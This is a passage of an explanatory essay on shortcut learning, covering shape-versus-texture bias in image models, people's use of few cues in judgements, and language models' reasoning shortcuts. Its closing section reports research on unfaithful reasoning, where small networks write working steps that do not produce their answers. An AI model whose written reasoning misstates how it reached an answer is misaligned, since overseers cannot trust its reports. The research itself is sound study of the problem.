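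A preference score can also hide how well a network uses either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures, which gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. If training only made a network worse at recognising textures, its shape preference score would rise.

Kim and colleagues separated the two cues by testing shape and texture on different pictures. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each picture, they found the rank r of the correct label among all the network's labels and gave the network a score of 1/r, so a correct label ranked second scores 1/2. The network's average score on the shape classes is its sensitivity to shape, S, and its average on the texture classes is its sensitivity to texture, T.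 Its texture preference is T / (S + T).

A ResNet-50 with basic training scored 0.49 for texture preference on these pictures, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. The lower score shows that the network could use either cue about equally well on its own, at least for these classes. It does not show that the network would choose shape when the cues conflict, because they never do in the new test.

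### Learning new categories with several cues

People in these experiments have been recognising cats and elephants all their lives. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, instead taught people and networks categories that were new to both. Each picture showed a figure built from 30 to 55 coloured patches, which formed five horizontal or vertical segments. Each of the five categories had its own arrangement of segments, which the researchers call its shape. A second cue also predicted the category. Depending on the experiment, this was the location and colour of a single patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches or the colour of the whole figure.

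The team recruited 25 people online for each version of the experiment. Participants saw 300 training pictures for one second each, guessed the category of each and learned whether they were right. Between rounds of training, they classified new pictures without feedback. Some pictures contained both cues, some only the shape and some only the other cue, and in others the two cues belonged to different categories. Someone who had learned only the shape would do well whenever the shape was informative, but would score about 20%, as expected from guessing, on pictures with only the other cue.

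In one set of experiments, shape and a second cue each predicted the category perfectly. When the second cue was the patch, the segment or the patch size, people learned only the shape. Given the second cue alone, they scored between 20% and 24%, no better than guessing. When the second cue was the colour of the whole figure, 12 of the 25 participants relied mainly on shape and 13 mainly on colour, although the group's average looked as if people had combined the two cues.

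The researchers then changed the training pictures so that shape predicted the category in only 80% of them, while the other cue still predicted it in all of them. People still relied on shape and ignored the patch, the segment or the patch size. Colour was again the exception, as only 7 of the 25 participants in that experiment relied on shape.

The study's main network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. When shape and the other cue were both perfectly predictive, it learned something about shape in three of the four experiments but relied more on the other cue in all four. When the other cue was more predictive than shape, the network relied on it almost exclusively. Starting with a network retrained to prefer shape then made little difference, even when only its last layer could change. VGG-16 and AlexNet showed the same pattern.

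Malhotra and colleagues also calculated that an ideal learner with no prior preferences, given the same training pictures, would track both cues throughout. People did not, and neither did the network once one cue predicted better than the other.

People struggled to learn some of the other cues even without competition from shape. In a further experiment, the researchers scattered the segments at random, so that there was no shape to learn and only one cue predicted the category. Each group of ten participants had a different cue to learn. The network learned all four cues, whereas people reached 98.7% accuracy with the colour of the whole figure, 52.4% with patch size, 21.5% with the colour of one segment and 17.5% with the single patch.

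The researchers then told new participants which kind of cue to look for, showed them two examples, tripled the viewing time and offered a larger bonus. People still could not use the patch or the segment. A pilot study had shown that people could see the patches, since they could point to where a given patch had been with a typical error of a quarter of its width. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloads working memory. To learn which segment matters, people have to remember five colours from each picture and compare them with those in earlier pictures from the same category.

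These results are evidence against the claim that people use more cues than networks. When two good cues were available, most participants used only one, and they could not learn some of the cues that the network learned easily. But participants had to learn unfamiliar categories quickly. They had 300 trials, whereas the network could train on 2,000 pictures until its error stopped falling. Malhotra and colleagues accept that some people might switch to a more predictive cue with longer training. The results don't show how many cues people use to recognise objects they have known for years, or how they combine evidence in a considered judgement such as a diagnosis.

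### Shape and texture in current models

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, choose shape more often than the networks of 2018 did, but less often than people. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the original conflict images to a range of these models from 2023 and 2024. When the models had to pick an answer from a list, they followed the shape in 53% to 74% of the decisions that matched either cue, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Instructions changed the models' choices somewhat, as they had changed people's. One model's share of shape decisions ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt.

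In the same study, Gavrikov and colleagues tested whether the models weighed both cues. In the three models whose confidence they could inspect, nearly all the confidence for each answer went to either the shape or the texture. They conclude that the language part of the model uses only one cue, even though the image part passes on information about both.

Near-certainty alone would be poor evidence that a model used only one cue. Models convert raw scores into confidence with an exponential function, which turns a 5-point lead between two answers into 99.3% against 0.7%. A model could therefore use both cues and still assign one answer near-certainty. The ranking of the answers is better evidence. In one of the models, the shape and texture answers took the top two places in only 17.7% of cases, so the losing cue's answer usually did not come second.

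In other conflicts, these models seem able to combine evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, predicted models' choices between a conflicting text and image with a rule that adds up the evidence from each source and allows for a bias towards one of them. The rule also worked when they degraded the text or the image in ways they had not used to fit it. Under this rule, a model can give visual evidence more weight and still follow the text, because a clear sentence may provide much stronger evidence than a blurred picture.

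*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used the Stroop test, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. Models followed the word more often than the ink colour. This may be because CLIP encoded the shapes of the words more strongly and more distinctly than the colours.

Recent results also suggest that large models that mainly process images favour shape. CLIP came closest to people in the suppression experiments of Burgert and colleagues. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and several of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels. All of them had a significant preference for shape on the new pictures. On the older conflict images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models did, so conclusions about current models still depend on the choice of test.

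Learning from language may contribute to the change. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard image models still relied mostly on texture in a cue-conflict test, while models trained with guidance from language shifted clearly towards shape. Models that can generate images also tend to favour shape, according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), although the results varied considerably between kinds of object.

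The gap with people has not generally closed. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) still describes heavy reliance on texture as a basic difference between AI and human vision. The study trained models on images that imitated how sharpness, contrast and colour vision develop from infancy, and it claims that these models relied on shape more strongly than any reported before. If changing the order and quality of training images can have this effect, neural networks' preference for texture is not fixed.

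### Different cues or fewer cues?

Networks that rely on texture can still use evidence from all over a picture. BagNets, for example, examine only small squares of a picture and cannot relate distant parts to each other, so they cannot use an object's outline. Geirhos and colleagues report that a BagNet with squares of just 9 by 9 pixels included the correct ImageNet label among its first five guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50. More accurate networks also seem to use more kinds of cue. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture.

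The best evidence that people use more cues comes from the suppression experiment, in which people lost less accuracy than the basic ResNet-50 whichever cue was weakened. People may have had other cues to fall back on, or they may have used the same cues as the network but still recognised them in a smoothed or shuffled picture. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to remove several cues at once for people as well as for networks. CLIP came within about 3 percentage points of people under all four changes, so people's advantage over older networks does not extend to networks in general.

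The evidence that people and networks prefer different cues is much stronger. People choose shape over texture by a wide margin and many networks do not, although flaws in the conflict images make the exact size of the gap uncertain. When learning new categories, networks switched to whichever cue predicted them best, even after training that had given them a preference for shape. Most people kept using shape and ignored a cue that would have given them the right answer every time.

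## Do people weigh many factors when they judge?

Most people who learned new categories from pictures relied on a single cue. But the few-cues account also covers considered judgements, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a judge's ruling, and assumes that people weigh many factors when making them. Psychologists have tested this assumption for decades and still disagree about it.

### Trading one cue against another

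In a compensatory judgment strategy, several weaker cues can together outweigh a stronger one, whereas in a non-compensatory strategy no combination of weaker cues can.

Suppose someone choosing between two flats gives 4 points for the lower rent, 3 for the quieter street and 2 for the shorter journey to work. Flat A is cheaper, while flat B is quieter and closer, so B wins by 5 points to 4. This choice is compensatory, because B's advantages make up for its higher rent. Another person always takes the cheaper flat and considers noise only when the rents are equal. That person would choose A whatever other advantages B had.

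"Weighing many factors" combines the claims that people consider many cues and that they trade them off against each other. Someone can do one without the other. A person comparing apartments may check rent, noise and distance before finding a difference, then choose on that difference alone. Someone else may trade off two cues and never look at a third.

### Take-the-best

The best-known non-compensatory rule is take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* as a model of how people make guesses from memory. Their main example was deciding which of two German cities has the larger population. The rule ranks yes-or-no cues by validity. A cue's validity is the share of pairs in which the city with the feature is larger, counting only pairs in which one city has the feature and the other does not. Having a football team in the top league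 has a validity of 87%.

The rule has four steps:

1. If you recognise only one of the two cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess. If you recognise both, go on.
2. Recall the most valid cue for both cities.
3. If one city has the feature and the other does not, or you don't know whether it does, stop and choose the city that has it.
4. Otherwise, move to the next cue. If no cues remain, guess.

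The table shows what a person with complete knowledge would know about Hamburg and Cologne.

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | No | No |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Top-league football team | 0.87 | Yes | Yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | Yes | Yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | Yes | No |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | No | Yes |
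| University | 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | No | No |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | No | No |

The fifth cue is the first to distinguish Hamburg from Cologne, so the rule stops there and chooses Hamburg. This is correct, since Hamburg had about 1.65 million inhabitants in the data and Cologne about 0.95 million. The rule never reaches the licence plate cue, which points to Cologne.

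A person who counted features would find five for each city and have to guess. Weighting each feature by its validity would put Hamburg ahead by 0.02 points, the difference between 0.77 and 0.75. So a rule that adds up every feature and a rule that uses only one can give the same answer.

Take-the-best also leads to mistakes. Hannover had been an exposition site and Bremen had not, so someone using the rule would judge Hannover to be larger, although Bremen had about 38,000 more inhabitants.

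### A contest between rules

Gigerenzer and Goldstein asked colleagues in statistics and economics to suggest rules that would beat take-the-best, and tested five of them. They simulated people who recognised from none to all of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and who knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about the cities they recognised. Each simulated person compared all 3,403 pairs of cities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over people who recognised different numbers of cities.

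| Rule | 10% of facts known | 50% known | 100% known | Average over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 65.8 |
| Count features, weighted by validity | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Multiple regression | 62.5 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 65.7 |
| Count features equally | 62.0 | 65.9 | 69.1 | 65.6 |
| Weighted linear model | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| Unit-weight linear model | 62.1 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 62.1 |

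Multiple regression finds the weights that best fit the known populations and accounts for overlaps between cues. The two linear models at the bottom also subtract points for missing features, which often led them to choose a city the person had never heard of over a familiar one with many known negatives. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made both models choose the recognised city, the gap disappeared.

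Take-the-best did as well as the best competing method while looking up an average of 5.9 of 20 possible pieces of information. A simpler variant that checked cues in random order still averaged 64.7% accuracy.

The result also holds beyond German cities. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, report a similar comparison on 20 prediction problems, including house prices, professors' salaries and school drop-out rates. Multiple regression best fitted the cases used to set its weights, but take-the-best was more accurate on average on new cases, while looking up fewer than a third of the cues. They explain this by overfitting. Regression must estimate a weight for every cue, and with little data some weights reflect chance patterns in the sample. The few most valid cues tend to stay valid in new cases.

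Basing a decision on one cue is therefore not always a fault. But the new cases came from the same collections as the old ones, so the contest did not test distribution shift, where a cue that used to work stops working.

### Judges in two kinds of court

The contest showed that the rule can work, but it did not show that anyone uses it. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (Dhami, 2003) studied real bail decisions in two London courts. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial is supposed to consider all the relevant facts.

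Dhami compared two models. One follows the ideal of due process. It multiplies each fact by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a decision against the defendant if the total reaches a threshold. The other is the matching heuristic, a relative of take-the-best for single cases. It checks a few cues, starting with the one most strongly associated with decisions against defendants. If a cue has the unfavourable value, the heuristic predicts a decision against the defendant and ignores the remaining cues. If none does, it predicts a favourable decision.

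In both courts, the heuristic predicted the decisions better. The judges seemed to rely on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, which Dhami calls "passing the buck". Those decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the cases, so following them was not an indirect way of taking those characteristics into account. This is somewhat like the skin-cancer classifier's reliance on rulers, because a ruler in the picture and an objection to bail are both signs that someone, a doctor or an official, was already suspicious.

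Researchers in Israel later tried to reproduce the result with sentences from a traffic court in a large town. They coded 639 closed cases from two judges and chose eleven variables, such as the severity of the offence, the driver's age and previous offences, and whether anyone was hurt. They combined each case's fine, licence suspension and prison term into one score and split the cases at the median score into harsh and lenient. They fitted both kinds of model to a random half of the cases, used them to predict the other half, and repeated this 50 times.

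The best version of the heuristic and the best weighted sum predicted the sentences about equally well, with accuracy of only around 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The heuristic checked at most 1.7 variables on average, while the weighted sum used between 6.1 and 8.9, depending on how the researchers set the weights. The data therefore fit judges who look at one or two facts about as well as judges who weigh six or more, and both models leave a large part of the sentencing unexplained.

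The outcome also depended on which value of each cue the heuristic checks for, such as "man" or "woman" for the driver's sex. Suppose 300 of 400 men and 90 of 100 women received harsh sentences. Dhami's version checks whether the driver is a man, because more men received harsh sentences in total. The Israeli researchers got better predictions by checking for the value with the higher rate of harsh sentences (here, women). When they used Dhami's version, the weighted sum did significantly better than the heuristic.

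The two judges also differed from each other. One judge's sentences depended on combinations of facts, such as a defendant's ethnicity together with whether they came to court, but the researchers found no such combinations in the other judge's sentences. The strength of each cue's association with harsh punishment was uncorrelated between the two judges. Both judges declined to discuss how they reached their decisions.

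### Different methods, the same decisions

A model can predict someone's decisions well without describing how the person makes them. For example, if three cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1, the first outweighs the other two together, and the second outweighs the third. A person who adds up all three will always choose the same option as someone who stops at the first cue that differs. Gigerenzer and colleagues prove that the two methods agree whenever each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones, as it was in 4 of their 20 problems. In such cases, the choices alone can't show which method a person used.

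Another reason is that cues tend to go together. A prosecutor may object to bail because the charge is serious, the defendant has a long record and nobody can vouch for them. A judge who weighed those facts would often agree with the prosecutor, so a model that used only the prosecutor's view would predict the judge's decisions well. The heuristic's accuracy alone would not have ruled out this explanation, but Dhami also found that earlier decisions were unrelated to the characteristics of the cases, which counts against it in the courts she studied.

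Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, make a similar argument about the contest between rules. They trained several other models on the German cities: two that compared each new pair of cities with remembered pairs, a small neural network, and a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions. Take-the-best did better than the others with little training data and almost as well with a lot, but the differences were small overall. If so many methods succeed, the success of take-the-best is no evidence that people use it. The good score of the version with random cue order also suggests that this task is a poor way to tell methods apart.

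To tell the methods apart, researchers have to create cases where the methods lead to different choices. Chater and colleagues describe an experiment by Bröder (2000), in which people first learned from experience how valid each cue was. Bröder then varied whether the lower-ranked cues agreed with the top one. A person using take-the-best would never look at those cues, yet they substantially affected the group's choices. About 28% of participants in one study and 53% in another behaved roughly as take-the-best or a similar rule predicts.

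Chater and colleagues point out that even this leaves some doubt. Someone who bases each decision on a single cue, but does not always check the cues in the same order, will sometimes follow a lower-ranked cue. Across many trials, that person could appear to be combining cues.

In another experiment, Newell and Shanks (2001) had people buy information before choosing between two shares. Someone using take-the-best would stop buying after the first cue that distinguished the shares. People typically bought much more than that, although some bought too little and had to guess.

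### When all the information is in view

Much of the evidence for one-reason decisions comes from experiments that make information slow to get. Many use Mouselab, a program that hides each fact in a box, and participants open the boxes one by one with a mouse. Under time pressure, people using Mouselab mostly turn to non-compensatory strategies, and psychologists have often taken this as a sign of limited mental capacity.

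Glöckner and Betsch (2008), in *Multiple-reason decision making based on automatic processing*, argued that the limit came from having to open boxes to see the information. They showed some participants all the information at once and gave others the standard program with various time limits. When all the information was visible, people could weight and add up the cues extremely quickly. Glöckner and Betsch proposed that people combine cues automatically, much as they recognise a face without consciously examining each feature.

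*Fast and effective* (2018), a later experiment, supports them. It classified participants by which of three strategies best matched their choices. It classed 59% as weighting and adding all the cues and 29% as using take-the-best, while the third strategy gave every cue equal weight. People who weighted the cues were more accurate and took no longer. Matching choices to models always carries risks, but the speed is hard to explain if people have to work through a weighted sum step by step.

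Chater and colleagues had already questioned whether checking fewer cues is necessarily faster. It saves time if the brain retrieves facts one after another, but if the brain retrieves and combines them in parallel, as a neural network does, adding up ten cues may take no longer than finding the best one. They point out that people rapidly combine many cues when they understand speech, including cues from different senses. Their opponents can reply that recalling facts about cities is slower and more sequential than listening. Chater and colleagues accept that only experiments can settle this.

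In a second paper, *Modeling option and strategy choices with connectionist networks*, Glöckner and Betsch (2008) propose that an automatic system combines whatever information a person has, while a deliberate system controls the search for more. On this view, a person who opens only two boxes may still weigh the facts in both, and their apparent rule for ignoring evidence is partly a decision to stop searching.

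### Combining sight and touch

The most exact evidence that people combine cues comes from perception. When you hold an object and look at it, your eyes and hand each provide an estimate of its size, and each estimate contains some error. If the errors are independent, the most reliable way to combine the estimates is an average that gives more weight to the less variable one:

combined estimate = w × (estimate from sight) + (1 − w) × (estimate from touch)

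w = (1/σ_S²) / (1/σ_S² + 1/σ_T²)

Here σ_S and σ_T are the typical errors (standard deviations) of sight and touch. Squaring a standard deviation gives the variance, and one divided by the variance measures reliability.

Suppose a block looks 55 mm tall, with a typical error of 1 mm, and feels 58 mm tall, with a typical error of 2 mm. The reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, so sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 58 = 55.6 mm. Its typical error is √(1/1.25), or about 0.9 mm, which is smaller than that of either sense alone.

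If fog increases the typical error of sight to 4 mm, the weights reverse to 0.2 for sight and 0.8 for touch, and the combined estimate becomes 57.4 mm.

Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, measured how precisely people judged height by sight alone and by touch alone. They used these measurements to predict people's judgements with both senses, and the predictions were close. The strongest evidence that people combined the senses is that they were more precise with both than with either alone, since someone who always relied on the better sense could do no better than that sense alone. This is a much stricter test than checking which of two models predicts more decisions.

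These experiments used objects that people saw and felt in the same place, as Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note. Averaging the two signals would make less sense if they might come from different objects. Another reason to use both senses is that one can take over when the other is unavailable (Ernst, 2006).

Near-optimal weighting can also look like ignoring a cue. If estimates from touch have ten times the standard deviation of estimates from sight, touch gets a weight of about 1%, and few experiments would detect its influence. Someone who seems to use a single cue may therefore be combining two with very unequal weights.

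However, the experiments involve only two cues, and both measure the same thing in the same units. A defendant's criminal record and steady job have no common unit, and no formula gives their correct weights. The results show that people can combine evidence well without effort, which makes automatic integration more plausible elsewhere but doesn't establish that judges deciding on bail do anything similar.

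### Stopping at one reason

The evidence suggests that people use both kinds of strategy rather than only one. Their choice seems to depend most on how much effort it takes to find information. People are more likely to stop early when they must open boxes, search their memory or gather documents. Time pressure also encourages stopping early, but Glöckner and Betsch's results suggest that it does so largely by limiting the search, since people can combine visible cues quickly.

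Chater and colleagues suggest that people can use a great deal of familiar knowledge at once, but struggle with a list of new facts they must first memorise. Most laboratory tests use new facts so that researchers can control what participants know. These tests may therefore underestimate how much information people combine in everyday life.

Feedback can shift people from one strategy to the other. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto (2002) in which participants used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. Take-the-best determined about 90% of the answers that the researchers marked as correct for one group, and a weighted sum did so for the other. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more common over time in the first group and less common in the second.

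Expertise has varied effects on how people judge. Nosofsky and Bergert (2007) found that people who practised a task at length learned to treat combinations of features as single cues, and then checked those one at a time. An expert might therefore decide on one cue that sums up several others. The traffic judges, by contrast, had experience without feedback. They handled dozens of cases a month, with only a few minutes for each, but had no clear standard for telling whether a sentence had been right, so they had little opportunity or incentive to learn better weights.

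Some choices are non-compensatory for reasons unrelated to mental effort. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the example of a person in deep financial trouble who could escape it by killing someone. Most people would not weigh the money against the killing. A single reason is also easier to explain and defend, which may matter to a judge who has to justify a decision.

Recognising an object in a photograph meets several of the conditions that favour combining cues: the whole picture is visible at once, the objects are familiar, and nobody has to pay to look again. But seeing a cue is not enough if a person has never learned that it matters. People could see the coloured patch, for example, but did not use it.

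## Do language models take shortcuts when they reason?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and people use them for tasks that seem to need reasoning, such as arithmetic problems. A right answer doesn't show how the model reached it, just as a right label for a photograph doesn't show which cue an image model used. Researchers therefore test language models much as they test image models, by making cues conflict, deleting parts of the input or adding something that should make no difference. Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the written steps may not be what produced the answer.

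### Judging by shared words

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A model could get this right without understanding either sentence, by answering "follows" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. But it would then also wrongly answer that "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The actor was paid by the judge".

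McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote 30,000 sentence pairs to test whether models use this rule or two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000 pairs. One was BERT, among the best language models of the time, which scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the new pairs, all four models answered "follows" almost every time. On the pairs where that answer was wrong, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%.

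The shared-words rule usually gave the right answer on the training data, so training did little to push the models toward a better one. In MNLI, 2,158 pairs supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negative such as "not" in the first sentence but not in the second, so a model could label them correctly with another shortcut, treating a negative as a sign of contradiction. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and the object, although it probably had the information it needed, since other researchers had found that the same version could match verbs to their subjects.

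Adding 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, an increase of about 8%, largely fixed the problem for most of the models. But this did not always help with sentence types that the researchers had left out. In one case, whenever the first sentence of an added pair was passive, the second did not follow from it. BERT then scored 0% on pairs where the second sentence did follow from a passive first sentence, so it may have exchanged one shortcut for another.

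McCoy and colleagues also gave some of the pairs to people. Three linguists scored 97%, and 95 online workers averaged 76%. Workers on the same platform had scored 92% on MNLI pairs in another study, so the new pairs were harder for people too, but people's mistakes had a different pattern from the models'. The workers were right 75% of the time when the second sentence followed from the first and 77% when it did not. Anyone who relied on shared words would have done well on the first kind of pair and badly on the second.

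The shared-words rule fits the few-cues account poorly, because a model that uses it has to check every word of the second sentence. The model ignores word order, so its errors come more from which cue it uses than from how much of the text it processes.

### Questions cut to a word or two

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted a word that seemed to matter little to the model, much as Carter and colleagues later masked pixels. They stopped when any further deletion would have changed the model's answer. On average, 2.3 words remained for a model answering questions about a paragraph, 1.5 for one doing natural language inference and 2.3 for one answering questions about a picture. One question about a paragraph asked what Nikola Tesla had spent an investor's money on. The model gave the same correct answer when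 the only word left was "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The researchers shortened only the question (or, for inference, only the second sentence), so the models still had the whole paragraph, picture or first sentence. A paragraph often contains few plausible answers, so a model may find the right one with little help from the question. But the remaining text does not always justify the model's confidence. One paragraph gave the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question asked where the Broncos had practised. With "Broncos" deleted, nobody could tell which team the question meant, but the model still named the Broncos' ground with about 90% confidence.

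For each task, the team took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and showed the full versions to one group of people and the shortened versions to another. The models answered both versions correctly because the shortening method preserved their original answers.

| Task | People, full text | People, shortened text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Inference, sentence follows | 76.4% | 27.7% |
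| Inference, neither follows nor contradicts | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| Inference, sentence contradicts | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1% | 40.6% |

The scores for the paragraph task measure how much people's answers overlapped with the correct ones. People did much worse on most of the shortened items. Their scores fell less on two kinds of inference items, perhaps only because people tend not to answer "follows" when shown a fragment.

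Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. They argue that models never see such fragments in training, so they never learn to be uncertain about them. They then trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs. For questions about a paragraph, the average number of remaining words rose from 2.3 to 5.0, while accuracy on ordinary questions stayed about the same (77.4% before and 78.0% after). Because the number of remaining words can double without any loss of accuracy, it is a poor measure of how many words the model uses when it has the whole question.

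### An irrelevant clause in an arithmetic problem

The models in these early tests gave only an answer. Later models write out their working first, which might prevent shortcuts. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 of these later models on school arithmetic in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled each template in 50 ways to make 5,000 problems. Each prompt also included eight worked examples.

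In one version of the test, the team added a clause that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Two of the models, o1-mini and Llama3-8B, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives average accuracy for five of the models. The middle column comes from a version with two extra clauses that do affect the answer.

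| Model | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses that matter | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Extra length does not explain the drop. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, handled two additional relevant clauses well, but adding one irrelevant clause lowered its accuracy by 15 percentage points. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause helped some weaker models in this experiment, but not the stronger ones.

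Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data, where almost every number in a problem is needed. This would count as a shortcut, since turning every statement into an operation works on ordinary school problems and fails on these. Unlike shortcuts that rely on too few cues, this one uses too many. In the kiwi problem, the models used every number they were given and would have been right if they had left one out.

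Some of the added clauses are also misleading. In one problem, the solver must work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donation matters. People's scores on the same problems would help show how much of the drop comes from such wording. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not be confused by a change of names, but they give no measurements to support this.

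Another result from the same work is much less certain. Most models did slightly worse on problems with new names and numbers than on the original 100, possibly because they had seen the originals in training. Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued for a different statistical test, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the difference is not significant under that test's assumptions. The dispute does not affect the far larger losses caused by the irrelevant clause. All of these scores come from models from 2024 and earlier, and o1-preview already did much better than the rest, so the scores should not be taken to describe models in 2026.

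### Unrelated remarks and familiar sentence patterns

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added irrelevant sentences to math problems. They used a cheaper model to search for sentences that caused errors, then tried these on stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. If the original error rate is small, a model can still be right nearly every time after that rate doubles. The researchers also chose these sentences because they caused errors, so a typical irrelevant remark would probably do less harm.

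Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied sentence patterns, which are sequences of parts of speech that recur in training data. If questions about places usually have one grammatical pattern, a model can learn to associate that pattern with the topic, and this association sometimes overrides what the words mean. A model may then answer "France" to a nonsense string that contains "Paris" and has the grammar of a question about where Paris is, because it relies on the pattern and the name together instead of the meaning.

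Useless cues can also enter a collection of reasoning problems by accident. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small models on logic puzzles. The model must decide whether a statement can be proved from a list of facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C". In randomly generated puzzles, the answer was more often yes when the statement appeared many times (a correlation of 0.43) and when there were more rules (0.28). Both correlations make sense, since more rules offer more routes to a proof, but a model could use these counts to guess the answer without looking for a proof.

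To remove these clues, Vompa and Tammet added puzzles to the training data that were minimally edited to reverse the answer while keeping the counts nearly the same. The correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.02. They then tested the models on puzzles built by a different method. On the largest and deepest puzzles, the extra data raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points for models that answered directly. On puzzles no larger or deeper than those used in training, it helped only when the model was also trained to produce both a direct answer and a written proof. The gains were less certain for answers that followed a written proof. On puzzles of the original size, they were between 4 and 7 points, with margins of error about as large.

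### Models that skip their own working

If a model writes out its steps and then gives the right answer, the steps may have produced the answer or may only accompany it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied the difference in small networks of three layers, which they trained from scratch on two million sums of the form

a × b − c → d − c → answer.

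The arithmetic wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12. For example, 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19, and the answer is 96. The network can reach 96 from the middle step, which takes one operation, or it can ignore the middle step and work from the original problem, which takes two.

The researchers changed the middle step to find out whether a network used it to get the answer. If they replace 18 with 50, a network that uses the middle step should answer 31, because 50 − 19 = 31, while one that skips it will still answer 96.

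When the training sums contained no errors, the networks used the middle step of their working to get the answer. Calculating the answer directly from the problem would also have fitted the data perfectly. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on the simplest rule that works. They then put random wrong numbers into 1% of the problems and 10% of the middle steps. The network first learned to use the middle step, which gave it about 90% accuracy. With more training, its predictions became uncertain whenever the problem and the middle step disagreed. It then began to ignore the middle step, and its accuracy rose to about 99%.

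A network trained on data with errors in the written steps can learn to write steps that it does not use. This differs slightly from a shortcut, because a network that computes a × b − c directly has learned a correct rule and will still give right answers if the errors in the data change. However, its middle step will mislead readers about where the answer came from.

A further experiment did include real shortcuts. The problems had the form (a − b) × c, with plus sometimes replacing minus, and the arithmetic wrapped around at 38. When c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever a and b are. When c is 19, the answer is 0 if the bracket comes to an even number and 19 if it is odd. Wang and colleagues also count c = 2 as a shortcut, though a weak one, since only 2 of the 38 possible values of the bracket then give 0. On these problems, the networks more often gave a right answer after a wrong middle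 step, and changing the middle step had less effect on their predictions. The team concludes that shortcuts make networks more likely to skip intermediate steps.

These measurements cannot show that the network skips a step, because a network that followed its working perfectly would produce the same pattern. Any number multiplied by 0 is 0, so replacing the middle step with a wrong value doesn't change the answer. When c is 19, a random replacement leaves the answer unchanged half the time. If the three values of c are equally common, a network that follows its working would keep the same answer in about 52% of these problems after a random replacement, compared with 5% or less for other values of c. To show that the network skips a step, researchers would have to find an effect larger than this.

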